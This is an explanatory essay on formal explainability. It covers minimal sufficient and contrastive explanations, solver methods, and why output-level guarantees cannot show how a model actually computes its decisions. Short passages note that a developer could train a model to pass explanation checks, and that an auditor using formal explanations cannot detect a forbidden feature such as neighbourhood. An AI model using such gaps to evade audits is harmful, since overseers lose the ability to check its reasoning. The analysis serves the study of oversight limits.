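# Can a minimal explanation of an AI model be right for the wrong reasons? Formal explanation guarantees and faithfulness

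## What a minimal explanation guarantees and what faithfulness asks

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to give reasons for a model's outputs, which the best-performing models do not provide themselves. A neural network that sorts loan applications, for example, is a long chain of arithmetic, and no programmer wrote the rule by which it refuses an applicant. Much of the field therefore produces post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for a decision after the model has been trained. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, score the importance of each input feature, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that such methods rely on sampling and approximation and carry no guarantee. Formal explainability, a smaller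 field that dates from about 2018, uses proofs. Its methods return a set of features and prove that, as long as these features keep their present values, the model's output stays the same whatever values the other features take.

To decide whether a minimal explanation can be correct and still misdescribe how the model works, we need to distinguish three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The first is the model's prediction that the applicant will default. The second is the explanation read as a claim about outputs, that the model refuses any applicant with this income and this debt. This can be true even if the model's predictions are bad. The third is the explanation read as a claim about the computation, that the model refused because it weighed the income against the debt. A formal proof establishes the claim about outputs, but a loan officer who sees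 "income, debt" on a screen will probably take the explanation as a claim about the computation.

### Sufficient sets, minimal reasons and contrasts

Formal explainability treats a classifier as a mathematical function. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) number the features 1 to $m$ and let feature $i$ take values from a domain $\mathbb{D}_i$. The feature space $\mathbb{F}$ contains every combination of values, and the classifier $\kappa$ maps each point of $\mathbb{F}$ to a class. In principle, one could write $\kappa$ out as a table with a row for every possible input. Every definition below gives the same answer from that table as from the model's code.

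Take an input $\mathbf{v}$ that the model puts in class $c$. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for that decision if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c .$$

In other words, every input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on $S$ gets the same class, including inputs that will never occur, such as a nineteen-year-old with forty years of employment. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledges this as a possible criticism and mentions work that first infers which combinations of feature values are realistic, then explains the decision under those constraints.

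The set of all features is always sufficient because it leaves nothing free to vary, so researchers look for minimal sets. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It is also called an abductive explanation (AXp), a prime implicant explanation or simply a "sufficient reason". "Minimal" can mean subset-minimal, where no proper subset is sufficient, or cardinality-minimal, where no other sufficient set has fewer features. Most researchers working on neural networks settle for subset-minimal sets because they are much easier to find.

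A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers the opposite question, what would have to vary for the class to change. It is a subset-minimal set $Y$ for which

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c .$$

The quantifier is now "some" instead of "every", so a contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one change to the features in $Y$, with the rest fixed, alters the class. It guarantees nothing about other changes to the same features, so Ignatiev and his co-authors distinguish it from a counterfactual explanation that guarantees the new class.

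The minimal sufficient reasons for a decision determine its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Each minimal sufficient reason is a subset-minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and each contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set that shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient reason. If a sufficient set $S$ shared no feature with some contrastive explanation $Y$, changing the features in $Y$ could flip the class without changing $S$, which contradicts the sufficiency of $S$. Conversely, if $S$ shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient, then some input agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on $S$ and has another class. The features on which that input differs from $\mathbf{v}$ must contain a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with $S$, which is a contradiction. So a person who has all the minimal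 sufficient reasons for a decision can compute all the contrastive explanations, and learns nothing new about the model by asking for them.

### Three features worked by deletion

Ignatiev and his co-authors illustrate their definitions with a function of three yes/no features:

$$\kappa(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 1 \ \text{ if } (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The input $(1,1,1)$ gets class 1. The standard way to find a minimal reason for this is the deletion method. It starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each feature if the remaining set is still sufficient and keeping it otherwise.

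| Features held | Feature dropped | Can the output become 0? | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | No, because $x_3=1$ | 2, 3 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | No, because $x_3=1$ | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes, at $(0,0,0)$ | 3 |

The method returns $\{3\}$. One pass is enough because removing features never makes an insufficient set sufficient. If a set without feature 3 is insufficient, so are all its subsets.

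Running it in the order 3, 2, 1 gives $\{1,2\}$ instead. Feature 3 can be dropped because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Dropping feature 2 as well would allow $(1,0,0)$, which has class 0, so feature 2 must stay. Dropping feature 1 would allow $(0,1,0)$, also class 0, so feature 1 must stay too. This explanation is as correct and subset-minimal as $\{3\}$, but the two have no feature in common. Only $\{3\}$ is cardinality-minimal. The contrastive explanations are $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and the minimal sets that share a feature with each of them are $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$.

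The example also shows why the method removes features one at a time. Either feature 1 or feature 3 can be removed from the full set on its own, but removing both leaves $\{2\}$, which is not sufficient.

### How a solver does the check, and how far it gets

With three features, a person can read the table. With 784 pixels, the table has too many rows, so a solver has to do the check. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to do this for neural networks. They write the model as a set of constraints, fix the values of the features in the candidate set, and require the output to be something other than $c$. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the candidate set is sufficient. If the solver finds one that does, it is a counterexample, and the feature just removed goes back into the set.

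The constraints for a network are less exotic than one might expect. A standard unit computes $y = \max(0,\ \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$. The encoding introduces a slack $s$ and a binary switch $z$ and writes

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = y - s, \qquad y, s \ge 0, \qquad z = 1 \rightarrow y \le 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow s \le 0 .$$

The switch forces either $y$ or $s$ to zero, so $y$ equals the sum when the sum is positive and zero when it is negative. Solvers for mixed integer linear programs accept this encoding directly. The deletion method then calls the solver once per feature.

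A cardinality-minimal set is much harder to find than a subset-minimal one. The problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which in practice means the worst case needs exponentially many checks, each already NP-hard for a network. The reduction in size can be modest. On a dataset of votes in the US House of Representatives, with 16 votes per member, the subset-minimal reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues computed averaged 4.56 votes and the smallest ones averaged 3.46.

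Their experiments with handwritten digits illustrate the method's early limits. The networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only had to tell two digits apart. The method took about 53 seconds to find a subset-minimal explanation, which kept on average 64% of the pixels, and it found no cardinality-minimal explanation within an hour. It tried to drop pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The authors call this "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but concede that it gives a user no reasonable hint of why the image got its label. When they started from the pixels farthest from the centre instead, the explanations looked better, even though the network was the same.

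Little has changed for explanations in this plain sense, which hold over the whole feature space. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, an invited talk at the SAT 2026 conference on satisfiability solving, Marques-Silva (2026) dated the first experiments on neural networks to 2019 and saw "no observable improvements since then". Other models do much better. For example, a minimal reason for a decision tree can be computed in polynomial time. Marques-Silva also warned that publicly available explainers have turned out to contain bugs, which is a concern for every proof in this area.

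Progress on networks has come from asking for less. A distance-restricted explanation covers only the inputs within some distance $\epsilon$ of $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{v}\rVert \le \epsilon \ \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c .$$

This is the question of adversarial robustness, whether a small disturbance can change the predicted class, with some of the features held fixed. Many software tools can check this. Exact verifiers answer yes or no but run out of time on realistic networks. Faster ones compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer. If class $c$ has the highest score even under the worst-case bounds, it also has the highest score in the real network. Otherwise, the bounds may have been too loose, and the feature stays in the explanation although an exact check might have shown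 that it could be removed.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) takes the bound-based approach about as far as it currently goes. The method computes an upper bound on how much varying each feature could help a rival class. It then frees a batch of features whose combined contribution cannot change the decision, recomputes tighter bounds, and repeats. On ResNet-2B, a compact network with two residual blocks that classifies the 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, a single round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. The repeated version freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. For the full pipeline, the paper reports an average of 241 freed pixels, which leaves about 783 in the explanation. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory, so these explanations are minimal only relative to the bounds.

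That is a real technical advance, but the guarantee is rather narrow. With $\epsilon = 2/255$, the network is guaranteed to keep its answer if each freed pixel shifts by at most two steps on a 255-step brightness scale while the other three quarters of the image stay fixed.

The same paper shows that subset-minimal explanations are not necessarily the smallest. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, VERIX+, an existing exact tool, took 185 seconds to produce provably subset-minimal explanations averaging 338 features. Boumazouza and colleagues produced explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, but without a proof of minimality.

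Restricting the model also makes the problem easier. In a neural additive model, the output is a sum of small networks that each take one feature as input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) cuts the number of verification queries for such models from exponential to logarithmic. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, finding the smallest sufficient set becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again once features can interact, even if each summed component depends on only a small fixed number of them. As of 2026, no such method exists for state-of-the-art networks, because the verification queries do not scale that far.

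### What faithfulness asks

None of these definitions covers how the model gets from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\kappa(\mathbf{x})$. An explanation that gets this right is usually called faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

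Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness in the literature rest on assumptions that their users seldom state. One of these, the "Model Assumption", holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a formal explanation that was right about all the outputs would also be right about the reasoning, and therefore faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg record that researchers rely on this assumption and leave the discussion of its merits for later, but even very short programs can provide counterexamples to it.

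They also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will depart from the model's reasoning somewhere, and a determined critic will find where. They would prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation could be faithful enough for a given task or in a given region of the input space. By contrast, a set of features is either sufficient or not, which is a good part of the appeal of formal explanations.

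Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from plausibility. If we replace a system that has a faithful, convincing explanation with one that has a different decision process, but keep the explanation, it is just as convincing as before but no longer faithful. We can add to their example that if the new system has the same outputs as the old one, a proof that the explanation is sufficient also still holds.

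Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.) An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness when its steps match the model's internal steps. An explanation that produces the same outputs through a different algorithm therefore lacks explanatory faithfulness. Formally, explanatory faithfulness requires that, over a data distribution $D$, the intermediate values $\mathbf{s}_i$ that the explanation gives for each layer $i$ closely match the model's activations $\mathbf{x}_i$.

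By this standard, a minimal sufficient reason is an unusually strong claim about the model's behaviour. The model gives the stated output on every input in the space that meets the reason's condition, not just on typical data. But the reason is only a set of features, with no intermediate values to compare with the model's activations. It becomes a claim about the computation only when a reader adds the missing steps ("it looked at the debt and refused"), which no solver has checked.

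### Small explanations and Goodhart's law

Explanations need to be small partly to rule out the trivial answer that lists the whole input, and partly because human readers have limits. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey appeals to the known cognitive limits of human decision-makers and admits that formal explanations can be significantly larger than people can take in. Size is also easy to count, so it has become the standard for scoring explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that since the verifier already guarantees that an explanation is correct, size "becomes the only metric" for comparing formal explanations, and smaller is strictly better. This is sensible for comparing two algorithms on one network, but using size to judge how good an explanation is substitutes a count of features for understanding.

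Stand-ins of this kind are subject to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from this version and distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not too rare, hard optimisation tends to find them, and the strong form becomes more likely.

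Schuff and colleagues provide some direct evidence from explanations. They studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer a question and pick out the sentences that support the answer. The leaderboard scores each system by how much its output overlaps with answers and sentences that people had marked. When the researchers had crowdworkers rate the output of ten of the systems, they found that the scores correlated poorly with the ratings and became less informative the more the field used them. The study assumed that the explanations were faithful, so the decline it found was in how well the scores tracked usefulness to readers.

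*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures described by Goodhart's law by mechanism. Suppose someone has a goal $G$ and keeps only the cases in which a measure $M$ is high. For explanations, $G$ might be a correct account of the model's computation and $M$ smallness.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, then choosing the highest $M$ also selects for favorable noise, so $G$ comes out lower than $M$ suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this affects every inexact measure. Likewise, the smallest of a thousand valid explanations is probably small partly because of accidents unrelated to how the model works.

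Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read low in a storm beyond its design limits. Similarly, short explanations may well go with simple computations among ordinary models, but that would not be evidence about a model whose every decision has a one-feature reason.

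In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. Explanation size is easy to change in this way. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each pixel counts as one feature, though its three colour values could have been counted separately. This choice is reasonable, but it divides the size of any given explanation by three without adding any information about the network.

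Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. A developer who has to attach short explanations to a model's decisions is in a similar position to the breeders, because the developer can change the model as well as the explainer. If the developer trains the model until its decisions have short sufficient sets, it will pass every check described above, because those checks take the model as given.

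## Two programs with the same outputs and the same minimal explanations

The Model Assumption, that the same predictions mean the same reasoning, fails even for two-line programs. Programs P and Q each take two yes/no features and return 1 or 0.

```
P:  if x1 = 1, return 1          Q:  if x2 = 1, return 1
    otherwise return x2              otherwise return x1
```

Both compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$", so they agree on all four possible inputs. They differ in which features they read on the way.

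| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | P reads | Q reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| (1,0) | 1 | $\{x_1\}$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$, then $x_1$ |
| (0,1) | 1 | $\{x_2\}$ | $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| (0,0) | 0 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $x_2$, then $x_1$ |

On the input (1,1), holding $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output whatever $x_2$ is, and holding $x_2$ at 1 does the same whatever $x_1$ is. Holding neither feature doesn't guarantee the output, because (0,0) gives 0. So $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are both minimal, by subset and by cardinality. The deletion method returns $\{x_2\}$ if it tries to drop $x_1$ first.

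Suppose the explanation returned for P is $\{x_2\}$. This explanation is a theorem about P, and no smaller one exists. But P returned its answer before reaching the line that mentions $x_2$, so $\{x_2\}$ is wrong as an account of what P did on this input, although it would be right for Q.

### Why a longer list of reasons does not help

The deletion method is not to blame. Let $E$ be any procedure that takes a function $\kappa$ and an input $\mathbf{v}$ and returns an explanation. If $\kappa_P = \kappa_Q$, then

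$$E(\kappa_P, \mathbf{v}) = E(\kappa_Q, \mathbf{v}),$$

because $E$ received the same thing twice. If the two programs computed their answers differently, an explanation specific enough to describe one computation misdescribes the other. This covers minimal reasons, contrastive explanations, counts of how often a feature turns up in the reasons, and any future method that needs only the table of outputs.

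We cannot tell P from Q even with every minimal reason for every input. The table above lists them all, and they are the same for both programs. In general, the complete list of reasons, each with its class, contains the same information as the table of outputs. We can find the reasons from the outputs by checking every set of features, and we can recover the outputs from the reasons because every input has at least one reason, which comes with a class. So collecting more reasons brings us closer to knowing the complete function, but it cannot show us how a program computes that function.

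Two networks with identical outputs have the same minimal explanations, even when an exact solver works from their weights instead of a table of inputs and outputs. The solver encodes the weights as constraints, but whether the output can change depends only on the function. Methods that rely on bounds, like that of Boumazouza and colleagues, can produce different explanations for two such networks because the bounds can be tighter for one than for the other. That difference reflects how well the bounding arithmetic suits each network. It would take a separate argument to connect it to how either network reaches its decision.

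### What the guarantee does imply about the process

A proof of sufficiency still has some consequences for the computation. Let $R(\mathbf{v})$ be the set of features that a deterministic program reads when it runs on $\mathbf{v}$. This set is always sufficient. Take any input $\mathbf{x}$ that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on $R(\mathbf{v})$, and run the program on both. The code alone determines which feature the program reads first, so both runs read the same feature, and they find the same value because that feature is in $R(\mathbf{v})$. The program is then in the same state in both runs, so it reads the same second feature, and so on until it stops with the same output.

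The deletion method can shrink the set of features the program read to a minimal reason, so the program must have read all the features in at least one minimal reason, and at least as many features as the smallest one contains. It must therefore also have read any feature that belongs to every minimal reason. Changing such a feature alone can flip the class, and a program cannot respond to a change in a feature it never reads. On the input (1,0), for example, $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal reason, so every program with this function has to read $x_1$. Q does so after reading $x_2$. On (1,1), the two minimal reasons have no feature in common, so we can conclude only that the program read at least one of the two features.

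We can't strengthen this result without looking beyond the function. Take any minimal reason $S$ for the decision $c$ on $\mathbf{v}$. We can write a program with the same outputs that first checks whether the features in $S$ have the values they have in $\mathbf{v}$, returns $c$ if they do, and otherwise looks up the answer in a table. On $\mathbf{v}$, this program reads only the features in $S$. So each minimal reason completely and accurately records what some program with these outputs reads on $\mathbf{v}$, but we can't tell from the outputs whether that program is the one we have.

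For neural networks, even this limited result is nearly empty. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products, so the network reads every feature on every input. The theorem then tells us that the set of all features is sufficient, which we knew already. Here are three tiny networks that each compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$" on yes/no inputs:

$$\begin{aligned} N_P &= x_1 + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) \\ N_Q &= x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \\ N_S &= \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) \end{aligned}$$

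All three networks read both features. On (1,1), the hidden unit of $N_P$ is at 0 and $x_1$ supplies the whole output. In $N_Q$, $x_2$ supplies the whole output. $N_S$ adds the features to get 2 and then subtracts 1, so both contribute equally. The minimal reasons are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ for all three networks, and only their intermediate values differ.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

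Something similar happens in larger networks that weren't built to illustrate a point about explanations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Plotting a hidden neuron's value at each pixel also produces a picture, so a person can look at every intermediate step.

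The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing parents for the next generation from 15 candidates. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated the images. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. They describe the resulting skull as "effectively identical" to the original.

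The neuron pictures from the two networks look nothing alike. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Varying one weight alone in the bred network changes how far the mouth opens, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, varying single weights just distorts the picture.

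Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the trained network has the same tidy organisation spread over mixtures of neurons instead of single ones. They looked at the neurons in coordinates found by principal component analysis and varied the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained.

The two networks are only roughly a large-scale P and Q, because their outputs match to the eye on a pixel grid, which falls a little short of computing the same function. Kumar and colleagues also write that the bred network "knows" the skull is symmetric, which is a stronger claim than the neuron pictures can support. But wherever the networks' outputs agree, a minimal explanation of why a certain pixel is dark, in terms of its coordinates, would be the same for both. We could not learn from it whether the network builds the left and right halves of the skull together or separately.

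Every definition of a sufficient or contrastive set varies the input $\mathbf{x}$ of a model $\kappa_\theta(\mathbf{x})$ while keeping its weights $\theta$ fixed. Kumar and colleagues varied $\theta$, and two networks that agree on every $\mathbf{x}$ can give different outputs once $\theta$ changes. P and Q also agree on every input, but if we replace the second line of each with "otherwise return 0", P depends only on $x_1$ and Q only on $x_2$.

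Kumar and colleagues anticipate the objection that none of this matters as long as the picture is right. They answer that learning consists of changes to the weights, so a network that represents the symmetry once is easier to turn into something new, such as another face. They suspect that large models have the same internal disorder and that it makes them generalise less well and limits their creativity. The results of changing the skull networks' weights support their argument, but the claim about large models remains a hypothesis.

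### Implementation invariance as a virtue

Some researchers want explanations to ignore a model's internals. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose an axiom called implementation invariance for attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. The axiom requires identical scores for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. They argue that crediting input features for an output does not depend on how the function is implemented. They add that training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on its random starting point, and that this difference should not change the explanation.

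They give an example of two equivalent networks:

$$\begin{aligned} f &= \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big) \\ g &= \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1 - 1) - \max(0,x_2)\big) \end{aligned}$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the inner expressions are equal. If it is less than 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks return 0. At the input (3,1), both return 1. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the slope of the function along a straight line from a baseline input, here (0,0). It gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 for both networks. DeepLift, an older method, passes differences from the baseline back through the network unit by unit. Its scores match those of integrated gradients for $f$, but for $g$ it gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1.

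Sundararajan and colleagues count this against DeepLift. Yet the two networks work differently, and DeepLift's scores depend on that difference: $g$ subtracts the 1 from $x_1$ before it brings in $x_2$, while $f$ subtracts it from the total. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to pairs of features, defends the axiom because otherwise the scores may encode "unimportant aspects of model structure". That is a fair defence if we want to know which inputs the function is sensitive to, but the structure is important if we want to know how the network got its answer. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". SHAP also satisfies the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), so the invariance argument applies to its scores as well as to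 formal proofs.

The Model Assumption turns the axiom into a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg derive from this assumption that an explanation method is unfaithful if it interprets two models differently when they make the same decisions. They cite researchers who trained one model to mimic another and used the pair as a counterexample. But a method that prints the features a program has read can fail this test while being correct. On (1,1) it prints $x_1$ for P and $x_2$ for Q, and it fails because these two correct explanations differ. A method that prints $x_1$ for both programs passes, even though Q read only $x_2$.

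Explanations should ignore some differences. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, for example, rearranges the weights but changes nothing of interest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. They place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm. By that standard, an explanation should stay the same when the model moves to another chip but should differ between P and Q. Implementation invariance, despite its name, requires the explanation to stay the same in both cases.

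### The same problem in the study of minds

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before deep networks existed. Zenon Pylyshyn called a computer model of a mental process weakly equivalent to the process if the two have the same inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm. P and Q are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Philosophers were debating the distinction by the early 1970s and attributed it to Jerry Fodor. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that the distinction is needed because, if one algorithm produces the given outputs from the given inputs, indefinitely many do, and the outputs provide no evidence for choosing among them.

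Psychologists cannot directly observe the procedure a person uses to reach an answer, so they look for evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as reaction times. Similarly, P finishes early whenever $x_1$ is 1 and Q whenever $x_2$ is 1, so someone who timed them precisely enough on the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) could identify them without reading their code.

Pylyshyn (1998), in *What is Cognitive Science?*, also rejected the idea that psychology aims to predict behaviour. If it did, he wrote, much of the work would already be done, since we can predict that people who fall off a building accelerate at roughly 10 metres per second every second. A minimal sufficient reason also predicts behaviour and, like the law of falling bodies, can do so without describing any of the model's internal processing.

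In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible course of an hour-long conversation. It finds the conversation so far in its memory and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet one could lack intelligence because of how it processes information. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Neither side doubts that looking up a reply is a different process from thinking of one, and that difference is enough for the argument about explanations. A table that stores a loan model's decision for every possible applicant has the same minimal reasons as the loan model, even if the model weighs income against debt and the table only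 looks up the stored decision.

### Which rock broke the bottle

The theory of causation also has definitions that separate P from Q. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would otherwise have shattered the bottle a moment later. Most people think Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

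Suppose that the model of the story has only three variables, for Suzy's throw ($ST$), Billy's throw ($BT$) and the shattered bottle ($BS$). Then $BS = ST \vee BT$, which is the function that P and Q compute. The two throws play the same role, and Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both as causes. To get the right answer they add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH .$$

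These are also the equations of $N_P$, with $x_1$ as Suzy and $x_2$ as Billy. When the inputs are 0 or 1, its hidden unit $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ equals 1 only if $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ is 0, just as Billy's rock hits the intact bottle only if Suzy's rock hasn't already hit it.

In Halpern's later, simpler version of the definition, an event is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while some set of other variables, possibly empty, stayed at their actual values. A further condition excludes superfluous parts of a cause. If we hold $BH$ at 0, since Billy's rock never hit, and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw was not a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that,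 for the same equations, returns Suzy's throw and her hit as the only causes.

On (1,1), this definition picks out $x_1$ in $N_P$, $x_2$ in $N_Q$ and both features in $N_S$. It distinguishes networks that have identical minimal reasons because it lets us hold a hidden unit fixed while we change an input.

According to Halpern and Pearl, we can argue that one event and not the other was the cause only if we have a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. They also raise the objection that adding variables for the hits builds the desired answer into the model. They reply with a version that tracks the bottle from moment to moment under the same equations throughout, and it gives the same result. The objection is weaker for a neural network, whose hidden values exist whether or not anyone puts them in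 a model. But someone still has to decide which groups of neurons to treat as one variable, and rival circuits may fit the same behaviour.

A feature in a minimal sufficient reason fits an old idea of a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) develops twelve formal definitions based on this idea. One requires only that setting an event guarantees the outcome, regardless of the path between them. Beckers rejects this definition because it counts Billy's throw as a cause, and prefers one that requires the event to be sufficient along a network of intermediate variables.

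So an explanation that is called causal doesn't necessarily describe a computation. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, apply the theory of actual causation to image classifiers. Their causal model has one variable per pixel, which records whether the pixel is visible or masked, one for the output, and none in between. They prove that a causal explanation in this setting is equivalent to a minimal sufficient reason. They also write that the resulting sets of pixels reveal "important information about the inner workings of the model". This seems doubtful, because their causal model has the same shape as the three-variable version of the bottle story. If two groups of pixels are each sufficient, it cannot show which one the network relied on.

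### Reasons for a decision without its history

Many people who ask for an explanation don't want to know how the program computed its output. Suppose P accepts an applicant on the input (1,1) and the bank gives $\{x_2\}$ as the reason. The applicant can rely on this reason because the bank will accept her again as long as $x_2$ stays at 1, whatever happens to $x_1$. It makes no difference to her that P never read $x_2$. Likewise, if a judge dismisses a case on the first good ground and never considers the second, the second is still a good ground for dismissing it.

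*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives an example of how useful such a guarantee can be. A bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. If the bank tells the applicant that this income and deposit are sufficient, the applicant may spend 20,000 of the savings, and will then be refused. But savings of 45,001 secure the loan whatever the values of the other variables. Beckers calls this direct sufficiency and identifies it with the prime implicant explanations of formal explainability. The applicant can rely on it without knowing whether the bank's software checks income or savings first.

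The reply works for questions about the outputs of a fixed model, but not for an auditor who has to find out whether the bank used a forbidden feature. Let $x_1$ mean that the applicant has a sufficient income and $x_2$ that she lives in a favoured neighbourhood. On (1,1), Q accepts her because of her neighbourhood and never reads her income, yet a formal explainer may return $\{x_1\}$, a correct and minimal reason that doesn't mention the neighbourhood. If the auditor only cares who gets a loan, P and Q are equally good or bad, since they accept the same people. But if the bank may not consult the neighbourhood of anyone with a sufficient income, P complies and Q breaks the rule for every such applicant. To tell them apart, the auditor will need the code or a log of what the program read.

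## An admissions classifier with several correct reasons for one decision

The bank's reason $\{x_1\}$ does not show which feature Q read. It also leaves out a fact about the outputs, which is that the neighbourhood determines who gets the loan among applicants without a sufficient income. An auditor can prove facts like this from minimal reasons alone, if she sees the right ones.

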